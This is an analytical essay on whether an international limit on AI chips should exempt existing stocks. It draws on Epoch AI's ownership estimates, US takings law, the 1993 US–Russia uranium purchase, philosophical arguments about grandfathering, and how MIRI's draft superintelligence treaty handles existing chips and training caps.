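# Whether exempting existing AI chips from a treaty limit entrenches the leaders

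## What a chip limit would exempt, and who holds the chips

An AI chip is a processor built mainly to train or run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Some proposals for international control of AI would limit how many of these chips a state or firm may own, and the drafters of such a limit must decide what happens to the millions of chips already running in data centers. Exempting what a party already holds when a new limit takes effect is called grandfathering. It would favour the handful of firms, most of them American, that built up their stocks early. Without an exemption, the states where those firms are headquartered may never sign the treaty.

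### What the chips do and what a treaty could limit

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output fits the training data. Running it means using the final numbers to process a user's request. Both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does many of these multiplications at once. More chips therefore allow bigger models, more experiments and more users. Researchers often measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, which express its capacity as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, a laboratory with 1 million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

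States might want to limit chips because they fear AI itself. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the danger of humanity losing control over AI far more capable than people. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic US representative, reposted it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. A pause needs something that inspectors can check. Chips are easier to check than code, which anyone can copy, because they are physical objects that few companies make and that use a lot of electricity.

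Rivalry is a separate motive for a chip limit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, ranks computing capacity among the world's most important strategic resources because it increasingly determines which countries can build advanced systems and keep geopolitical leverage. A limit may therefore appeal both to states that want to cap the leaders and to leaders that want to hold their rivals where they are.

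A holding limit caps how many chips, or how much chip capacity, a party may own. A party's existing stock can put it over the limit on the day it signs.

A training cap limits the computation used to train any one model, whoever owns the chips. It doesn't require anyone to give up hardware, so there are no existing chips to exempt. But the owner of a million chips can still train many models at once, each just under the cap, and sell access to all of them.

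A limit on new production restricts how many chips factories may make in a year. Owners keep every chip already installed, so those chips are fully exempt even if the treaty has no clause exempting them.

### Grandfathering and baselines

Suppose state A owns 900,000 H100-equivalents, state B owns 100,000, and they agree to a holding limit of 200,000 each. Without an exemption, A must get rid of 700,000. If existing chips are exempt, A can keep all 900,000 but can't add more, while B can only grow its stock to 200,000.

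Negotiators could also set each party's limit as a percentage of its baseline, the number of chips it was recorded as holding on a set date. At 110%, for example, A's baseline of 900,000 gives it a limit of 990,000, and B's baseline of 100,000 gives it 110,000. A could then add 90,000 chips, nine times as many as B.

The choice of date can matter more than the percentage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. If the record had closed a year earlier, a party that grew with the market would have had a baseline a third as large.

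### Who owns the stock, and where it stands

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are hyperscalers, the largest owners of clouds and data centers. At the end of 2025 they together owned 71% of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, so a freeze at the later date would have preserved a larger share for them. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly its own TPUs, which was roughly a quarter of the world total according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

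These figures are estimates, because nobody publishes a register of AI chips. For the dataset behind them, *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI estimates how many chips vendors delivered, mainly from their revenue, and assigns the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The headline figures are medians from simulations that allow for uncertainty about how many chips were delivered and who bought them.

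Some of the gaps in Epoch's data would matter a good deal in setting baselines. The dataset covers chips from five suppliers (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon) and lists a significant minority of the capacity under "Other" owners. Some data centers that Epoch attributes to a technology company are jointly owned with outside investors. Epoch also counts chips at about the time of delivery, which can be months before they start running. It estimates that vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A treaty that exempts "installed" chips could therefore exempt 20% to 40% less capacity than one that exempts chips already bought.

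At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. That is less than any one of the top US hyperscalers owned, and the Chinese share has been falling. Epoch's count excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch thinks smuggling may be significant, in the tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, but is unlikely to reach the millions needed to close much of the gap.

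China's share depends heavily on the unit. Europe 2031, using the same Epoch data, puts it at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts of electrical power, because Chinese hardware needs more electricity for the same work. If negotiators recorded baselines in gigawatts, China would start with more than twice the share it would have in H100-equivalents, but each gigawatt would give it less computing than the United States would get.

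All of this concerns who owns the chips, rather than where they are. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, estimates that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%. All the major AI data centers publicly reported across Europe appear to add up to less than the single cluster that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. These shares were at least a year old by December 2026, and the market tripled in 2025, so they are a better guide to rank than to exact size.

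US hyperscalers often build data centers abroad, and a treaty would have to settle which country's baseline includes the chips in them. Chips in a Google data center in Finland would count toward the American baseline by ownership and the Finnish one by location. This distinction may become less important. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says that President Donald Trump stated on 20 November that his administration would not allow American companies to build data centers overseas.

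### Owners and users

Several of the firms that own most of the chips do not train the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. In September 2026, Epoch estimated what hardware five leading developers were using for research, training and serving their models at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
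|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. The rest served other cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems such as those that choose advertisements and social media posts. Epoch's intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their chips between the laboratory and other uses. A treaty that assigned baselines to chip users would depend on the companies' internal figures for that division.

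An exemption for chip owners would first benefit the companies that rent chips to AI developers. OpenAI would have almost no exempt chips of its own, and it would keep its 1.7 million H100-equivalents only as long as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a company that rents out AI chips) kept renting them to it. Under a freeze, it could not buy replacements if a lease ran out. Anthropic's position is even more awkward because Google, one of the two main companies it rents from, also owns a direct competitor.

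How chip owners would treat the companies that rent from them is hard to predict. Prices for an hour of GPU time rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch attributes this to tight supply and considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. If the stock of chips were fixed, owners could presumably charge even more. But competitors do rent to each other at a high enough price. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of the neighbouring data center, for up to $15 billion a year. Renters may also become owners before any treaty takes effect. Anthropic was planning to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

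### Three measures of entrenchment

An incumbent is a firm or state with a large stock of AI chips when the limit takes effect, and a latecomer is one that has few or none and wants more. A rule entrenches the incumbent if it makes the incumbent's lead last longer than it would have lasted without the rule. There is more than one way to measure the lead:

- **Share of the total:** the incumbent's stock divided by everyone's stock.
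- **Absolute gap:** the incumbent's stock minus the latecomer's.
- **Years needed to catch up:** if the incumbent holds A and multiplies its stock by *a* each year, and the latecomer holds B and multiplies its stock by *b*, the latecomer draws level after ln(A/B) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*) years. If *b* is no larger than *a*, it never does.

They can conflict. Suppose again that state A has 900,000 chips and state B has 100,000, and that without a treaty A's stock would grow by half each year and B's would double. B would catch up after 7.6 years, but the gap would first widen from 800,000 chips to about 3.9 million in the sixth year.

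Under the holding limit of 200,000, with A's stock exempt and both sides allowed to replace chips as they wear out, B reaches its limit after one year. A's share is then 82%, against 87% without the treaty, and the gap is 700,000, against 1.15 million. B is better off on both measures, but it can never catch up while the treaty lasts. Without the treaty, it would have caught up within eight years. Whether the exemption entrenched A depends on which measure one thinks matters, and on whether B could really have kept doubling.

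The result depends heavily on that last assumption. China's share is falling, so at recent growth rates its companies would never catch up with the rest of the world, with or without a treaty. Other shares can change quickly when no rule fixes them. Epoch works through a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. Their combined share then doubles in two and a half years. All three measures count only hardware, so they leave out chip ageing and any gains from better algorithms.

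### The argument against an exemption and the argument for one

Opponents of an exemption object that the leaders bought their chips while there was no limit, and latecomers could not do the same once the treaty took effect. The exemption would give legal protection to a lead that competition might have eroded. The exempt chips could also extend that lead. As Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the market, computing capacity yields stronger models, which bring in customers and revenue and help to produce the next generation of models. Firms that expect an exemption have a reason to install as many chips as they can before the cut-off date, which is the build-up the treaty is supposed to stop. States with few chips would be giving up their chance to build a large stock, and they too can refuse to sign.

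Supporters of an exemption argue that the leaders will agree to stop adding chips only if they can keep the ones they have. A treaty binds only those who join it. About three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, and the biggest US technology companies were on course to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone. A government that has to hand over or switch off what its firms have just bought has a strong reason to stay out. If the United States stayed out, a limit by location would cover only about a quarter of the world's capacity, and the American stock would keep growing. Latecomers would then face a larger gap than under an exemption. Confiscation would also give owners a reason to hide chips, while an exemption would give them a reason to declare every one.

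### Where things stand in December 2026

No publicly known treaty limits how many AI chips a state or firm may own. The closest thing to a negotiation between the leading powers is a dialogue that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, set up in Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says the dialogue is for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI. It also lists a further exchange in November and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents.

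The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. ChinaTechNews.com's account of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), adds that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

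The Shenzhen summit of 19 November did not visibly change that. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The most specific result was one Bessent described afterwards. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, but added that this had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks.

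CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither China's account nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned chips, and that the White House had not yet released its own account when CNA wrote. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The United States did tighten its own export controls on chips that week. A rule that took effect on the day of the summit requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

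## Taking, buying or leaving existing chips

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for agreements between states, a treaty doesn't bind a state that hasn't consented to it. A government can therefore refuse to sign, and it signs only if it expects to be better off inside the treaty than outside. The argument that confiscation would make a chip treaty impossible rests on this.

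### When an incumbent would sign

State A from the earlier example has 900,000 H100-equivalents. The dollar figures that follow are invented. Without a treaty, A expects $100 billion in benefits from its present chips and the ones it will add, but it also faces a 10% chance that the race ends in a disaster costing it $500 billion. A freeze would lower both the benefits and the danger, and a cut to 200,000 chips would lower them further.

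| Outcome for A | Benefits | Chance of disaster | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | $100 billion | 10% | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Freeze at 900,000 | $70 billion | 2% | $10 billion | $60 billion |
| Cut to 200,000 | $30 billion | 1% | $5 billion | $25 billion |

A comes out $10 billion ahead under the freeze and $25 billion behind under the cut, so it signs one and refuses the other.

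The answer changes if the danger is greater. If the chance of disaster is *p* without a treaty, *p*/5 under the freeze and *p*/10 under the cut, then in billions of dollars, no treaty is worth 100 − 500*p* to A, the freeze 70 − 100*p* and the cut 30 − 50*p*. A prefers the freeze to no treaty once *p* passes 7.5%, and the cut to no treaty once *p* passes about 16%. At 20%, A would accept the cut if it were the only treaty on offer, but it would prefer the freeze until *p* reached 80%. An alarmed incumbent can therefore hold out for an exemption if it thinks the other states are alarmed enough to grant one.

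A would also accept the cut if it were paid enough. At the original 10%, it needs more than $25 billion to choose the cut over staying out, and more than $35 billion to choose it over a freeze. The 700,000 H100-equivalents it would surrender cost roughly $12 billion at recent average prices. A wants more than that because it would also be giving up its lead.

The value of staying out depends on what other states do. If they would limit their own chips anyway, A gets some of the safety without signing. They can also make refusal less attractive. American firms rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make most of their advanced chips, and TSMC relies on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, so a coalition that included both places could stop A's stock from growing whether or not A signed.

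A state's decision also depends on its domestic politics. The US can't ratify a treaty without the consent of two thirds of the Senate, and the firms that would lose their chips can lobby senators, while the benefit of reducing the danger is spread over everybody. All this makes confiscation without payment unlikely while governments think the danger is moderate, though some cuts to existing stocks could still be possible.

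### What a buyout would cost

Epoch AI's table of chip sales adds up to about 12.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of June 2025. According to a Russian news report on newer Epoch estimates, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), peak capacity grew 2.6 times over the following year. Multiplying the two gives about 33 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026, which is approximate because the figures come from different editions of the data.

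The price per unit is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million chips of the H100's generation, or $25,000 each. Other reports give prices from about $20,000 to $40,000. At $25,000 per unit, the mid-2026 stock would cost $825 billion.

That is probably too much, because newer chips give more computing per dollar. Nvidia's B300 sells for around $43,000 but counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, or about $17,000 per H100-equivalent. Google pays its supplier about $11,700 for a TPUv7, or $5,000 per H100-equivalent. Across the sales in Epoch AI's table from 2022 to the autumn of 2025, buyers paid about $304 billion for 18.1 million H100-equivalents, an average of just under $17,000 each. Buying the mid-2026 stock at that price would cost about $560 billion. The biggest US technology companies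 were due to spend more than that on computing clusters in 2026 alone.

The true figure could be much higher or lower. Most intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median. Applied to the whole stock, that gives a range of $370 billion to $840 billion, although errors for different chips should partly cancel out. The chip prices exclude servers, networks and buildings. Used chips should cost less than new ones, but the shortage that raised rental prices in 2026 would also raise their price.

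Waiting is expensive too. A stock that grows 2.6-fold in a year grows by about 60% in six months. If that pace held through the second half of 2026, the stock would reach about 53 million H100-equivalents and the bill would be about $900 billion.

A flat price per H100-equivalent would also underpay some owners and overpay others. The Russian report says that between mid-2025 and mid-2026 the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold, much faster than peak capacity. Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up half of peak capacity but about 73% of agent capacity. Blackwell owners would therefore hold out for more, while owners of older chips would be glad to sell. However, the 73% was calculated from specifications, and when Epoch AI tested one Blackwell system on a real model, the system delivered about half the calculated output.

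Most of the money would go to some of the richest companies in the world. If the five hyperscalers still own 71% of the stock, their share of the $560 billion would be about $400 billion. Some of that might go to investors who co-own data centers or, as Epoch AI notes, to lenders who hold computing clusters as collateral.

Smuggled chips are harder to deal with, because buying them would reward the smuggling, but refusing to pay would give their holders a reason to keep them hidden. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China has access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Two teams independently reached nearly the same number, one by counting supply and the other by estimating what China's models need, but they claim to be right only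 to within a factor of ten. If the rented chips were bought out, the money would go to their foreign owners.

### Seizing chips and restricting their use

The US government would have to pay for any American chips it took. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take private property for public use without just compensation, which courts usually set at market value. A treaty doesn't remove this duty, since the Supreme Court's leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) held that agreements with foreign governments cannot override the Constitution. The duty also covers movable property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court found that a federal programme had taken property by making raisin growers hand over part of their crop, and an order to hand over GPUs looks much the same.

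When a government restricts what owners may do with their property rather than seizing it, a court applies the test in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). It weighs the rule's cost to the owner, the expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action. Owners often lose these cases. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including those acquired lawfully before the ban, because the owners could still keep them or give them away. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), it held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

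A freeze on new purchases would therefore be fairly safe in an American court, and so would a training cap that left owners free to use their chips for other work. It is harder to predict how a court would treat an order to switch off every chip permanently. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court required compensation, with narrow exceptions, when a rule eliminates all of a piece of land's value, but it also warned owners of movable property that new regulation may make it worthless. The government could probably idle many more chips without compensation than it could seize, though no court has decided such a case for AI chips.

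Under the Fifth Amendment, the government can take the chips without their owners' consent, but it must pay for them. An owner who thinks the payment is too low can sue for more.

Investment treaties create a similar duty abroad. They typically allow a host state to expropriate a foreign investor's property only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with compensation, and they let the investor bring a claim in international arbitration. Many also cover indirect expropriation, where the investor keeps ownership but a rule destroys most of the investment's value. An American company with a data center in a country that has such a treaty with the United States could bring a claim if the host state seized its chips, and perhaps if it only ordered them switched off.

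Germany's closure of its nuclear plants gives an idea of the cost. The Swedish utility Vattenfall brought an arbitration claim, and in 2021 Germany settled its disputes with Vattenfall and three other utilities for about €2.4 billion. Newer investment treaties leave more room for regulation. Under the US model treaty of 2012, non-discriminatory rules protecting public health, safety or the environment amount to indirect expropriation only in rare circumstances. The parties to a chip treaty could also agree among themselves that it overrides their investment treaties, or set one scale of compensation for everyone.

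### Buying uranium from Russia

Governments have bought up a dangerous stockpile before. In February 1993, Russia agreed to take 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled nuclear warheads, dilute it to the level that power reactors use, and sell it to the United States over 20 years. The plan was to process at least 10 tons a year for the first five years and 30 tons a year after that. USEC, at first a US government corporation and later a private company, bought the fuel and resold it to American utilities. Monitors from each country visited the other's plants.

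The two governments expected the deal to be worth about $12 billion, and Russia eventually received about $17 billion. The deal nearly failed in the late 1990s over payment for the natural uranium in the fuel. Congress provided $325 million in 1998 to help settle the dispute, and Western companies contracted to buy much of the remaining uranium. The last shipment reached Baltimore in December 2013. By the US government's count, the programme had eliminated enough material for about 20,000 warheads, and the fuel had supplied roughly a tenth of American electricity.

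A chip buyout would cost over 30 times as much as the uranium purchase and would lack several things that made that purchase work. Russia was short of money and was selling material it no longer needed, while keeping a large arsenal. Chip owners, by contrast, are using most of their chips and ordering more. USEC, the American buyer, could also recover its costs by selling the uranium as fuel. Reselling the chips to AI developers would defeat the purpose of a buyout, and other customers would pay less for them.

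Buying the chips over twenty years would also be too slow. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip will likely last three to six years, so a programme that bought 5% of the stock each year would mostly be buying chips that were about to wear out. The dilution is easier to copy. A programme could pay owners to move their chips permanently to monitored, permitted work, such as running older models, which would cost less than buying the chips outright.

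### Whether earlier owners deserve to keep their chips

Paying or exempting owners may be necessary to secure a treaty, even if it is unfair. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that investors should generally bear the risk of legal changes, as they do with market changes. Promising to compensate or exempt them works like free insurance, so they invest too much in things that the law may later restrict. Opponents of a chip exemption fear that investors would likewise put too much money into chips before the cut-off date.

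The dates of purchase strengthen his argument. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published a widely signed open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's table, only about 1% of the capacity sold by mid-2026 had been sold by the end of that month, and more than 60% was sold in the last year. Nearly all of today's owners bought while people were openly discussing limits on AI. However, no legislature was close to passing a limit on chips, and the letter didn't ask for one.

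Michael Trebilcock, a Canadian legal scholar, took a more forgiving view in *Dealing with Losers* (2014). He argued that reforms that impose heavy losses on a few organised groups often fail, and that a government that refuses on principle to soften those losses may end up with no reform. The choice of cut-off date can largely reconcile his argument with Kaplow's. If negotiators exempt only chips bought before they first announce the cut-off, they protect earlier purchases without rewarding a rush to buy. This works best if the announcement comes as a surprise, which is hard to achieve when many governments are negotiating.

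Philosophers have mostly discussed grandfathering for greenhouse gas emissions, where it means giving larger emission rights to countries that have emitted more. Luc Bovens defended a limited form of it in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011). John Locke had argued that people can acquire unowned land by working it, as long as they leave enough and as good for others. Bovens applied this to the atmosphere, arguing that early emitters invested when there seemed to be room for everyone, and that their claims keep some but not all of their weight once the room runs out.

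Chip owners have a simpler claim to their hardware, since they paid for it. But an exemption also gives them a larger share of the total that the treaty allows, and that share needs a Lockean defence. It is doubtful that it meets Locke's condition of leaving enough for others. According to Epoch AI, the United States blocked sales to China of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips in October 2023 and of its H20 in April 2025. Chinese firms that wanted to buy as American firms did could not legally do so. An incumbent that helped to keep others out can't easily argue that it met Locke's condition.

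Carl Knight's *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2014) bases its case for grandfathering on present costs instead of past acquisition. Knight argued that people in high-emitting countries usually face higher costs in cutting emissions to a given level, and that this entitles them to somewhat higher emissions than people otherwise in a similar position. For chips, the argument would favour a country whose hospitals and businesses already depend on AI services over an equally rich country whose hospitals and businesses don't. It gives much less support to favouring the United States over a poor country with no chips. The argument protects the services people depend on, so a state could satisfy it while cutting the chips its laboratories use for training.

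Simon Caney rejected grandfathering in *Justice and the Distribution of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009). He argued that high past emissions give nobody a claim to emit more, and that rewarding them adds to the advantages of countries that are already rich while holding back poor ones. He also objected to dividing up emission rights in isolation from everything else people need. Both points apply to chips. The second suggests that negotiators could offer a latecomer a fair deal partly in something other than chips, such as money or access to AI services. The argument from historical blame is weaker for chips, because a worn-out chip adds little to the danger, while carbon dioxide from early emissions is still warming the planet.

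Knight's argument for an exemption seems the strongest of these, but it supports only a partial and temporary one. Given time, people who depend on a service can use it more efficiently or switch to another.

### Destroying the stock

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* magazine in 2023 for governments to shut down all large GPU clusters. Other supporters of a long halt would also destroy much of the stock of existing chips, along with advanced chip factories and their equipment. They fear that a treaty will eventually collapse and that the race will resume where it stopped if the chips still exist. If the chips and factories were gone, states would need years to rebuild them.

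One reply is that destroying chips makes cheating more valuable. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.3% of the mid-2026 stock and would give its owner little advantage. If states destroyed all but 500,000 declared units, the same cluster would be a sixth of what remained. Very large data centers are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, but small groups of chips are much easier. The advantage might last long enough to matter, though not forever, since a cheat couldn't replace worn-out chips once the factories were gone.

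A would also have to agree to destruction. It would be giving up more than in the example's cut, so it would have to believe in a greater danger or receive a larger payment. Governments could ask for less at the start by moving chips to monitored sites and switching off those they cannot safely let run, an approach close to the one in MIRI's draft treaty. Owners would lose the use of some chips but keep the hardware, and states could still destroy it later. However, a state that left the treaty could switch its chips back on within days, which is what worries supporters of destruction.

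## Two draft agreements and what they do with existing chips

MIRI's draft would leave existing chips with their owners but put nearly all of them under inspection. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop every state from developing AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. MIRI published it in November 2025 and a shorter summary in May 2026. The drafters accept that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist yet, but they wrote a full treaty text, with deadlines and terms for withdrawal.

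### Declaring and moving the chips

The draft covers any cluster of connected AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Each party has 120 days from the agreement's start to find the covered clusters on its territory, place them at declared sites open to inspectors, and send a register to the coalition's technical body. The register lists the chips' locations, types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where possible. Parties update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so an owner can't keep chips off the register by reporting them as broken.

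Owners keep title to their chips. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay where they are once they have monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents must move them into shared facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. They may keep running existing AI models or do work unrelated to AI.

Small owners therefore bear most of the burden of moving. A hyperscaler keeps its building and staff, while a university or start-up has to ship its chips to someone else's site. If the nearest approved site belongs to a hyperscaler, a start-up might have to pay a larger competitor for space.

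Large owners would come under monitoring first. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth day. They expect the smallest covered clusters to take until the second year, well past the draft's 120-day deadline.

### The limits on training

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A run of up to 10²² operations needs no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, an owner needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only training methods from an approved list. The draft bans larger runs, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

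Many existing models are over that threshold. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and MIRI puts about 30 of them above 10²⁵, beginning with GPT-4. Owners may keep running these models, but the draft bans any further training run on them above 10²³ operations. That is less than 1% of the operations used to train GPT-4, and about 3% of those the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. An owner who tried to improve an old model through a series of smaller runs would need the inspectors' approval for each run above 10²² operations.

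The ban would remove most of the advantage that a large stock of chips gives in building new models. The times below use the drafters' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed.

| H100-equivalents in use | Time to 10²² operations (approval needed above this) | Time to 10²⁴ operations (banned above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
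| 100,000 (state B) | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 900,000 (state A) | 11 seconds | 19 minutes |

An owner of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $17 million at the average price in Epoch AI's sales data, could train the largest permitted model in under 12 days. State A, with 900 times as many chips, would finish less than 12 days sooner. In practice its lead would be even smaller, because 900,000 chips can't work efficiently on such a small job. Without the ban, A could train a model with about 7.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, nine times as many as B could.

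The draft also narrows the loophole of training many models at once, each just under the cap. It counts a large search over training settings as a single run, restricts research into better training methods, and lets the technical body pause a whole class of runs if it sees worrying results. A could still run more approved projects than B, but it couldn't combine them into one much larger model.

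Some critics doubt that tracking down old chips is worthwhile, since new chips will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, not their share of the total. The figures support this, since 1% of the roughly 33 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026 could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ban threshold in under an hour if they went undeclared and ended up in one place.

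### The advantage that remains

The draft puts no limit on how many chips a party may own or how many users it may serve. If A and B run the same model, A can run nine times as many copies. A can also use the income from them to buy more chips, because sales between parties have a presumption of approval.

Incumbents would also keep models that nobody else could legally build. Suppose a company finishes training a model with 10²⁶ operations a month before the agreement takes effect. A latecomer that starts a month later could use only a hundredth as many. The draft gives other parties no right to a model they did not train, so the company would face no new competitor with a model of that size while the agreement lasted. The draft thus exempts existing models as well as chips, and the exemption for models may do more to entrench the leaders. The model exemption also gives developers a reason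 to finish their largest training runs before the start date.

Open models would help latecomers, because a state with enough chips could run them without training its own. DeepSeek, for example, lets anyone download its models. How much this helps depends on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones when the agreement starts. Better algorithms could also let a small new model match a larger old one, though the draft restricts research into such algorithms.

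If models can do AI research, running them could become a way of developing AI. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not clearly capable enough for this to matter much. They warn that if models could do much of AI development, the agreement would have to control how parties run models as well as how they train them. A's ninefold lead in running models would then also be a lead in developing new ones, which the ban on large training runs was supposed to remove.

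The exemption for chips also requires owners to switch off a cluster for as long as inspectors can't tell whether it is doing prohibited work. Inspectors may also slow the connections between chips, which hinders training more than running a model because training passes much more data between them. The drafters think that robust monitoring built into the chips is two to five years away, so until then inspectors would have to work on site. The largest owners have the most capacity to lose if monitoring fails.

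### Training caps and holding limits

The table compares the two kinds of limit for States A and B, measuring a model by the computation used to train it. The figures are for the case where both states train for the same length of time unless the cap stops them, and where B has had time to reach the holding limit of 200,000.

| Rule | A's largest new model compared with B's | A's capacity to run models compared with B's | Chips A gives up |
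|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 9 times | 9 times | None |
| Training cap of 10²⁴ operations | Equal | 9 times | None |
| Holding limit of 200,000, A's stock exempt | 4.5 times | 4.5 times | None |
| Holding limit of 200,000, no exemption | Equal | Equal | 700,000 |

A training cap lets A and B build equally large new models without A giving up any chips. An incumbent should find that much easier to accept than a cut to its stock, although it still loses the profits it expected from larger models. B can also keep buying chips, so the nine in the second row can shrink. Under a holding limit that exempts A, the 4.5 can't shrink as long as A keeps replacing its chips.

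A training cap is harder to verify than a holding limit, because inspectors need to know what the chips are doing, not just how many there are. The cap also does little about harms from running models at scale, such as mass unemployment. A state that fears those harms more than superintelligence would want a holding limit.

MIRI's draft could come close to a holding limit because the governing council may cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, at a level that allows replacements and modest growth. If the cap allowed only replacements, B could expand only by outbidding A for the new chips, and A would have income from nine times as many chips.

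### Terms for latecomers, outsiders and states that leave

The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and perhaps the only ones. All council members must agree to any decision the council initiates and to any amendment to the treaty. Other parties may only make recommendations. If Brazil joined the treaty and one of its universities wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations, the American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse permission. American companies would also need Chinese approval, but their government would have its own veto.

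Latecomers would also struggle to make their own chips. The council would have to approve any transfer of chipmaking equipment unanimously, even between two parties to the agreement. The draft also restricts research into better chips and better ways of making them. China would have good reason to resist that clause, since it could preserve TSMC's lead over its Chinese rivals.
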